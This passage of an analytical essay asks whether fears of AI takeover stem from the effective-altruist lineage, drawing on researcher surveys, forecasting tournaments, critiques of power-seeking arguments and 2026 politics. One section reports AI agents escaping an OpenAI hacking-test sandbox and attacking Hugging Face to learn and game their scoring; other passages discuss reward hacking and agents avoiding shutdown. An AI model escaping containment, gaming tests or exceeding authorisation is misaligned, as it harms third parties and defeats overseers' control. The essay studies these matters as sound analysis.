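| Preparing to sell shares to the public | Expected | Expected | Needs explaining |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the view that the warnings are only marketing, because a company that wants to look powerful would rather sell the product. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI fears a takeover, since ordinary prudence could also explain the decision. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents have already hacked someone has good legal reasons to be careful.

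Anthropic's move toward a share sale is the critics' best evidence. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company had confidentially filed draft papers with American regulators for a possible stock-market listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but observes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's summary of the essay describes Amodei as very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The defence that a safety-minded company needs money to stay at the front may be true, but it doesn't show sincerity, because an insincere person would also give it.

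A slowdown also might not favour the leader. Companies might keep their current positions, which would suit Anthropic, but a limit on the most advanced models restrains the leader first and gives others time to catch up. The regulation Amodei proposes in the passage quoted by The American Conservative would cover all American companies at the frontier. It would not apply to a small company until that company tried to compete there.

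If slowing down mainly benefits the leaders, companies that trail should oppose it. Mark Zuckerberg did, saying that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. But Hassabis and Musk, whose companies Alberto considers well behind Anthropic and OpenAI, backed Amodei. Musk's support consisted of the words "Dario is right", so it doesn't prove much. A company also risks little by asking for strict regulation from a White House that is hostile to the idea.

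A critic could explain all of these events by saying that a company that speeds up is greedy and one that pauses is advertising how dangerous its product is. But if nothing a company does could count against her view, then nothing it does can count as evidence for it. She can avoid this by saying in advance what would change her mind, such as a leading company stopping training for a year while its rivals continued, postponing its share sale, or supporting a law with large fines that would cost it more than its competitors. No leading company has done any of these. The 2026 pauses should still weaken her view somewhat, because pausing meant losing time in a race in which OpenAI was not clearly ahead.

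### How far to discount a company's word

As Geuss held, a belief's function doesn't make it false. A company that sells flood insurance gains when people fear floods, but the river may still be rising. AI companies' interests might explain why we hear about takeover so often, but they can't explain where the fear came from, since Turing and Wiener expressed it decades before chatbots were sold.

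A company's commercial incentives also affect how strong its warning is as evidence. Suppose a company would warn of takeover 80 per cent of the time if its systems were dangerous, and 60 per cent of the time if they were harmless, because the warning impresses investors. Its warning would then raise the odds that its systems are dangerous by only a third. If it would warn only 10 per cent of the time when its systems were harmless, the same warning would multiply those odds by eight.

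Price thinks critics make too much of motives. He compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals would fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously, and that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the people giving a warning unless they bear on the warning's credibility. Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has a stake in this too.

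His rule is sensible, and it gives us a reason to investigate a warning before we believe it. But the comparison also shows why motives matter. The shuttle engineers worked for the company that made the seals, and NASA, its customer, badly wanted to launch. Their warning was more credible because it went against their employer's interest. When an AI executive warns that his product may be too powerful, the warning at least partly serves his interest. Academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley support Price's case better, because they have no product to sell.

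A company's claims therefore deserve the most skepticism where it most clearly benefits from being believed, such as when it describes how powerful its unreleased models are or says its safeguards are good enough to release them. Critics of hype rarely mention the claims about safeguards, but these matter more for anyone who fears takeover, because a company that exaggerates its safeguards may release something it can't control, whereas exaggerating a model's abilities may mislead investors.

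Outsiders can check some of this. Hugging Face knew about the break-in to its systems before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word that the attack happened. Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide more evidence of this kind if they were free to publish what they found. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of them to banking regulators, whom banks obey because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators without such powers could tell the public that a model was dangerous, but they couldn't stop the company from releasing it.

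## Whether people outside the lineage reach the same judgement

If lineage explains the emphasis on takeover, people from other backgrounds should mostly not share it. Surveys of machine-learning researchers partly support this prediction. Many researchers with no ties to the AI safety community think AI might end in catastrophe, but they worry more about what people will do with AI than about misaligned systems.

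### What machine-learning researchers expect

Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. The group is itself part of the lineage. It began as a project of Yudkowsky's institute, and effective-altruist donors have paid for much of its work. But it invites every author it can reach from leading conferences and journals, so it doesn't pick respondents for their views.

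*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, first reported the 2023 edition of the survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. One question was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

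The newest edition came out in September 2026, using answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same question the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The median doubled while the mean rose by only two points, probably because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10.

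AI Impacts reports that the median estimate for outcomes of this kind has been at least 5 per cent in every edition of its survey. Between 2016 and 2023 the safety community grew many times over, but the median hardly moved. This is evidence against the idea that the community persuaded other researchers to worry, though the later rise in the median could reflect the community's influence as well as better AI.

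The respondents are not doomsayers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers, who seemed optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than it does now, and another 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if it developed more slowly.

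They also rank the dangers differently from the safety community. AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI making false information easier to spread, and 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70 per cent chose those levels for dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, for authoritarian control and for growing inequality. The figure for a powerful AI with badly set goals was 46 per cent.

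This is the best evidence that the takeover emphasis is peculiar to the community, because it compares outsiders' concern about misaligned AI with their concern about misuse. Its weakness is that deepfakes already exist, so a researcher can be extremely concerned about them and still think that a takeover, though unlikely, would be far worse. Also, 46 per cent is a high level of concern about a risk that critics often describe as a fantasy.

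Other surveys found similar results. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025 to name their main worry in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts how likely different dangers were to cause mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, their estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities, 21 per cent for cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons, and 18 per cent for concentration of power. Those figures are close together, as were the figures safety researchers gave in 2021. A loss of $100 billion is also far less serious than losing control of the future.

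### How far to trust the answers

Only a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached for its newest survey replied, and 15 per cent replied to the one before. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how large such an effect can be. Before a Harvard event on existential risk, people who had chosen to attend gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among researchers on almost the same question.

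Sceptics may also decline to take the surveys on purpose. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she knows of a few such cases, and that a tiny informal poll put them at perhaps 10 per cent of non-respondents.

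Even if a tenth of the non-respondents were sceptics who would have answered zero, they would make up only 8.5 per cent of everyone invited in 2023. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5 per cent. This assumes that the other non-respondents think like the people who answered. Nobody can check that directly, but the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question finished the survey.

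The most useful result for the ancestry argument comes from asking people how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 per cent said it had been a particular interest. AI Impacts found that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia, far from Berkeley and Oxford, had higher medians than the rest and were less likely to take part.

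So the 5 per cent figure does not come from readers of LessWrong. But people who have hardly thought about a question aren't much of an authority on it, and they may write 5 per cent out of politeness when they mean "probably not". Researchers who have thought hard about takeover know more, but most of them learned about it from the community's writings, so it is difficult to find people who are both well informed and independent.

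The wording of the questions also affects the answers more than it should. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, how likely it was that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. This was the closest of its probability questions to takeover, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The median for the general question, which covers that cause and every other, was 5 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one, so describing a mechanism apparently makes disaster easier to imagine. The same may happen to people whose work involves reading detailed takeover scenarios.

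Answers about dates also depend on how the question is worded. In the newest edition, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. These surveys can show that a worry is widespread among AI researchers, but not whether the right probability is 2 per cent or 20.

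### Forecasters who heard the arguments

Superforecasters' judgements are a better test than those of people who have never considered the question. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading one another.

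The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the median AI expert. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1 and 12 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, despite financial incentives.

About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective-altruist meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were much less worried, as the ancestry argument predicts. But the two groups also differ in what they know about AI and in how they learned to forecast. Isolating the movement's effect would require comparing AI experts who had attended meetups with equally knowledgeable ones who had not.

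The superforecasters' success with short-term questions may also bias them, because predicting that nothing dramatic will happen within a few years is usually right. The tournament asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by the end of 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Underestimating AI progress in mathematics doesn't make a forecaster wrong about takeover, but low estimates of takeover often rest on an expectation that progress will be slow.

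In a 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute tried to find the source of the disagreement. It brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

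They could describe each other's views well enough and disagreed little about the next few years, so neither ignorance of the other side's views nor short-term forecasts can explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. One of the questions whose answer would have narrowed the gap most was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but even that answer would have closed only a small part of it.

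The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute extended the period to a thousand years and included a wider range of very bad outcomes. The concerned group gave a median of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. Most of the sceptics therefore didn't consider disaster from AI absurd. They thought it would take longer, that people would have time to respond, and that anyone predicting an abrupt break with history should bear the burden of proof. Someone's background could easily affect where they place that burden, and it is hard to say what evidence would show they had misplaced it.

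Effective-altruist donors paid for Open Philanthropy's prizes for sceptical essays. They also fund the Forecasting Research Institute, which has produced some of the lowest published estimates of AI risk.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their opinions and their familiarity with the ideas behind AI safety. About 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to survive and gather resources. At least 57 per cent of the sample therefore agreed without knowing the term for this idea, which is central to the takeover argument.

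Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. A single survey can't show why. Sceptics may be unconcerned because they haven't done the reading, as people in AI safety like to conclude, but it's just as possible that people who find the subject silly don't read about it.

Few of these studies ask about takeover itself.

| Study | What it asked about | Does it single out takeover? |
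|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, general question | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | No |
| AI Impacts, control question | The same outcomes, caused by human inability to control AI | Nearly |
| AI Impacts, list of scenarios | Concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, among other dangers | Yes, but it measures concern and not probability |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Mass casualties or very large losses by 2030 | No |
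| Persuasion Tournament | AI killing everyone, or a tenth of humanity | No |
| *Roots of Disagreement* | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | No |
| Field | Whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | No |

A question about extinction covers a terrorist's use of an AI-designed pathogen to cause it, but not a takeover that everyone survives. A person's estimate of the chance of extinction could therefore be higher or lower than their estimate of the chance of takeover.

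### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Defenders of AI safety often point to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three computer scientists who did not come out of the Extropians list. Hinton and Bengio did research that helped make modern AI possible, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. All three had reputations and salaries before they spoke about existential risk.

Hinton knew of Bostrom's argument for years before he found it urgent. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker*, for a profile of Bostrom, that he didn't expect the kind of AI Bostrom described before 2070, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. By his own account, he came to see the argument as urgent in 2023 because his view of the machines had changed. Language models could explain why a joke was funny, and he had come to think that digital systems have a better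 way of learning than brains do, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share all of it at once.

Hinton's probabilities are less independent than his reasons. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not "an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. That figure was already in the news. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance at more than 10 per cent over the same period. Hinton may have been agreeing that someone else's number sounded reasonable, so we shouldn't count his remark as a second estimate.

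Bengio's account is similar. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but after ChatGPT he decided that it might take only a few years. He had already read Russell's book *Human Compatible* without acting on it, and has since said that wanting to feel good about his own work made it easier to ignore the risks. Critics who explain the fear of AI by its believers' needs should allow that needs can also lead people not to worry, since most AI researchers would prefer their life's work to be harmless.

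Russell's worry is older, and he took more of it from outside the community. The first edition of his textbook, in 1995, raised the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. *Human Compatible* (2019) starts from Wiener's warning about the purposes we give machines. Russell argues that his whole field was wrong to build systems that pursue a fixed objective, because people can't always state the right one. He also draws on Bostrom and on Steve Omohundro, and the idea of instrumental convergence builds on Omohundro's 2008 paper about the "drives" of AI systems. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to help launch Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016, but he had publicly warned about superintelligent machines two years earlier.

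None of the three reached his view in isolation, and Hinton and Bengio repeat parts of the argument that Omohundro and Bostrom made popular. But in the witness calculation, a second expert adds evidence if she would have noticed a mistake by the first. Hinton and Bengio are about as well placed as anyone to notice mistakes about how capable learning systems might become. But they have no special expertise in whether such systems would try to take power, so their testimony should count for less on that question.

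It's also easy to cite only people who agree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, heard the same arguments and finds them unconvincing. He was working for Meta at the time, which gave him an interest of his own, but Hinton was working for Google when he changed his mind. The three disagree despite having almost the same training and access to the evidence, so neither expertise nor membership of the lineage determines what someone will conclude.

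### The attack on Hugging Face

The behaviour of AI systems is better evidence than anyone's expectations of them. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote a technical report on the incident and invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

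SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says investigators found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and how to fool it.

The agents had a narrow goal, found that breaking into another company's systems would help, and worked together to do it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen. People in AI safety had predicted this general kind of behaviour for years, while critics often replied that software only does what people tell it to. Anyone can accept the investigators' findings without having a view on the singularity or the value of the far future, so the incident should raise everyone's estimate of how often capable agents will act without authorisation.

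The attack is much weaker evidence about takeover. According to the investigators, the agents wanted a better score, which is very different from wanting lasting control over anyone. They were also taking a hacking test, so it's less surprising that they hacked something than if OpenAI had asked them to book flights. People discovered the attack and contained it. The number of attackers is also less alarming than it sounds, because all 700 agents were built on one company's models and so were not fully independent of one another.

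Negligence at OpenAI may explain how the agents were able to get out, but not why they tried to or why they attacked anyone.

The incident would have been better evidence about takeover if the agents had tried to keep their access after it stopped being useful for the test, or to prevent OpenAI from switching them off. Researchers can look for such behaviour in future incidents, and critics and defenders could agree beforehand on what would count as an example.

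### An objection that needs no genealogy

Critics can attack the argument for takeover directly, without mentioning transhumanism. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who finds it very unlikely that machines will get out of control and destroy humanity, because she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. The philosopher David Thorstad develops a much more careful objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He starts from a version of the argument by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, which makes these claims about the period up to 2070:

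1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can pursue goals as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
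6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad focuses on instrumental convergence, which supports the third and fourth steps. He thinks people use the term for three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. The next is that many intelligent agents would actually pursue power. The third is that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this third claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and it is the one the argument needs.

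The first claim doesn't imply the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power only if it cared very little about everything else.

Safety researchers usually answer that a misaligned system would care that little. Thorstad replies that almost any system will be misaligned to some degree, since even one that valued green tea slightly too highly would count. Researchers have many examples of mild misalignment. An agent that was rewarded when it could see no dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But these were simple systems that could not understand what people wanted. Thorstad took an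 example from Russell and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Other researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. In the best-known theorem, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to possible states of the world, an agent does better by keeping more options open. For example, an agent might be able to either switch itself off or stay on and settle in any of three other states. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. "Off" has the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on.

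The first of Thorstad's three objections to this is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is dangerous mainly if the agent is already pursuing something terrible, and the argument was supposed to prove that it is.

In his second objection, he replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, five linked states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. Five of the eight states that can hold the highest reward are then in Dreamland, so most reward arrangements favour going there. If the theorem predicts what real agents will do, we could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that counting sheep for ever is much the same as being off, then counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

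The third objection is the most fundamental. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. A man who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her owes this to his upbringing, not to luck. His upbringing made value systems that favour robbing, murdering or blackmailing her unlikely, and training might do the same for an AI system. The theorem leaves training out, so we can't use it to estimate how probable dangerous values are.

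These objections seriously weaken the claim that nearly any capable agent would seize power, but they do less to weaken the worry that some particular agent might. A defender can drop the counting argument and argue instead from how companies train their systems. If training rewards success on long, difficult tasks and only sometimes catches cheating, it may produce agents that care a great deal about success and too little about the rules.

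The attack on Hugging Face also weakens Thorstad's reply about moral understanding. The agents that broke in could very probably have explained, if asked, why breaking in was wrong. GPT-4o's answer shows that it knows what a decent agent would say about tumours, but not what a system would do when a high score depends on doing something else. Still, cheating on a test is much closer to Thorstad's second claim than to his third, and no known incident is close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

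Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish this claim, but that doesn't show it's false. Someone who gave the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and the rest of Carlsmith's argument a 20 per cent chance if it is, would put the risk of takeover at 2 per cent. That is well below the estimates common in AI safety but about five times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. To go much lower, they would need a positive reason to expect that trained systems will care about people even when this conflicts with the systems' other goals.

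## The charge in American politics

The academics who traced AI safety to transhumanism and effective altruism mostly wanted tighter rules for AI companies. By September 2026 the Trump administration was using a very similar argument to resist such rules. It also attacked the fear of takeover directly, which most academic critics had not done. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Trump telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

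### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senator Schumer was leading the Senate's inquiry into AI, and each of his three main lieutenants on the subject had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay such people.

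The critics in Politico's reporting feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". They were applying the distraction argument to particular offices. The reporting showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but gave less evidence of what they advised or whether any senator changed a bill because of their advice.

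Conservative publications soon took up the story. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* repeated an objection from the AI-ethics researcher Deborah Raji, who said that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them. The magazine also printed Open Philanthropy's reply that it was separate from the Horizon Institute, which ran the fellowship. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and that another foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

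### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Accelerationists were already calling anyone who wanted to slow AI a "doomer" or a "decel", short for decelerationist. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen wrote that worry about AI risk had become a cult. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of a long campaign to demoralise society, so it condemned AI-ethics scholars along with the people they criticised.

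David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, extended the charge to the funders. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors. He pointed out that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

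The poll doesn't support that explanation. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the things the billionaires talk about. If the donors were trying to spread their own concerns to the public, they don't seem to have succeeded.

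### The quarrel with Anthropic

In early 2026 the administration clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, from a partisan newsletter, gives the most detailed account here. It reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company to lift its restrictions or lose a $200 million contract. It says Anthropic refused to lift those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, confirms that the two sides feuded over Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses.

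Dossier blames Anthropic's refusal on effective altruists who think their moral reasoning is superior. Anthropic said its reasons were that AI is not yet reliable enough to operate weapons alone and that no law governs its use in mass surveillance. Many civil libertarians would agree, and neither reason concerns takeover. In this case, critics attributed to effective altruism a position that people can easily reach without it.

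### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and said this was "not a marketing stunt". In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he says that current models pose no risk of extinction, but he fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

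Coxon's warning is hard to explain by money. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He also told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help people justify pushing ahead.

The charge about lineage fits him better. Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, cites a newspaper profile that places his formative years among London's rationalists. That background may have made him more inclined to see danger. But his main claim was about what his colleagues believe, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly confirmed it.

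Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development a few days after Coxon resigned. The following Monday, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The same day, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) in The Free Press. He compared effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard and accused them of trying to restrict people's access to AI.

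The New York Post joined in on 15 September. *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) attacked METR, the non-profit that Amodei wanted as an embedded evaluator, for its roots in effective altruism. METR does have such roots, as Transformer had already reported. The newspaper's next story was about the love life of Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and barely discussed his work, as Mother Jones observes.

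The Defense Department's post came a day before the New York Post story, but Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had both come out in the previous week. The post was therefore hardly unprompted, though The New Republic calls it "seemingly unprompted" and writes that it started the conflict.

The campaign then turned to Amodei. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a memo circulating in the White House, written by an outside political adviser to Trump. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and values "shrimp over families", names Amodei among the builders of the network, and calls his family's connections "the Anthropic knot". Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

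Both siblings say they are not effective altruists, but news reports describe Dario Amodei as an important early figure in the movement. The memo therefore exaggerates a real connection.

Defenders replied mostly by describing the movement's other work. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a reply to the complaint that effective altruists don't care about people, but it has no bearing on whether they are right about AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, concedes in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them.

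The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One poll can't show whether the attacks backfired, because people were also reading about AI agents hacking companies, which could have alarmed them too.

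### Shared premises, opposite policies

Left-wing and liberal writers attacked effective altruism in the same weeks. The New Republic describes it as an insular movement that grew through the patronage of Silicon Valley billionaires and gave them a moral excuse for getting rich. It calls Bankman-Fried's reported idea of buying the island of Nauru as a doomsday bunker "deranged, eugenic, and laughable". In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argues that the movement's excesses are much worse than the "doomerism" that bothers Trump.

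Some of the arguments are nearly the same. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, warns that Anthropic's share sale will send billions of dollars to "a dangerous cult". A month earlier, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) gave a similar warning from the right and put the philanthropic money from AI companies at well over $100 billion. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* also calls the movement a cult and, as Gebru and Torres had done, accuses it of coming close to eugenics.

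This resemblance doesn't prove that the right copied the left. The New American did repeat Raji's argument, and Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's research, but others looked up the connections themselves. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican recounts how right-wing influencers "followed the money" after Coxon's posts and kept finding effective altruism.

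| | Critics on the right | Critics on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A vanguard that wants to control AI | An insular group that defers to a chosen elite |
| Funders | Billionaires who pay to frighten the public | Billionaires who want a moral excuse for their wealth |
| Beliefs | Shrimp and future people matter more than American families | Future people matter more than people who need help now |
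| Who gains | Established AI companies, and China | Established AI companies and their owners |
| Policy | Build quickly, with few new rules | Make companies answer for the harm they already do |

Critics on the right and left agree on most of the premises but draw nearly opposite policies from them, so the shared premises can't determine the policy. Beyond those premises, critics on the right believe that China will win if America slows down, while critics on the left believe that AI companies are already hurting people and that governments should stop them. People can debate both beliefs without discussing who funds whom.

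Both sides can cite the same survey. Forlini reports that about 70 per cent of effective altruists lean left, which supports the administration's case, and that about 69 per cent are men and 75 per cent are white, which supports critics who think the movement is too narrow.

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, shares the premise about odd beliefs but wants ordinary regulation. Greenwood asks readers to imagine a country that pays researchers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people, instead of paying aviation experts to study drones hitting passenger jets. The comparison makes a fair case for hiring experienced safety engineers. But it likens the risk to an imaginary one, when OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier, an incident that an experienced safety engineer would also want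 to study.

Josh Marshall, who runs Talking Points Memo, considers the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (he calls them ERL) a mix of absurd ideas. Their popularity among people who fear AI gives him pause, but he concedes on the site that "we can’t go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

He is right, and a later post in Talking Points Memo suggests a further reason. Marshall notes that people from these movements are everywhere among both AI's developers and those raising the alarm. If their beliefs make them unreliable, that is a reason to distrust both their warnings and the systems they build. Someone who thinks a cult runs Anthropic should be more alarmed that Anthropic makes some of the world's most capable AI.

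### Disclosure and dismissal

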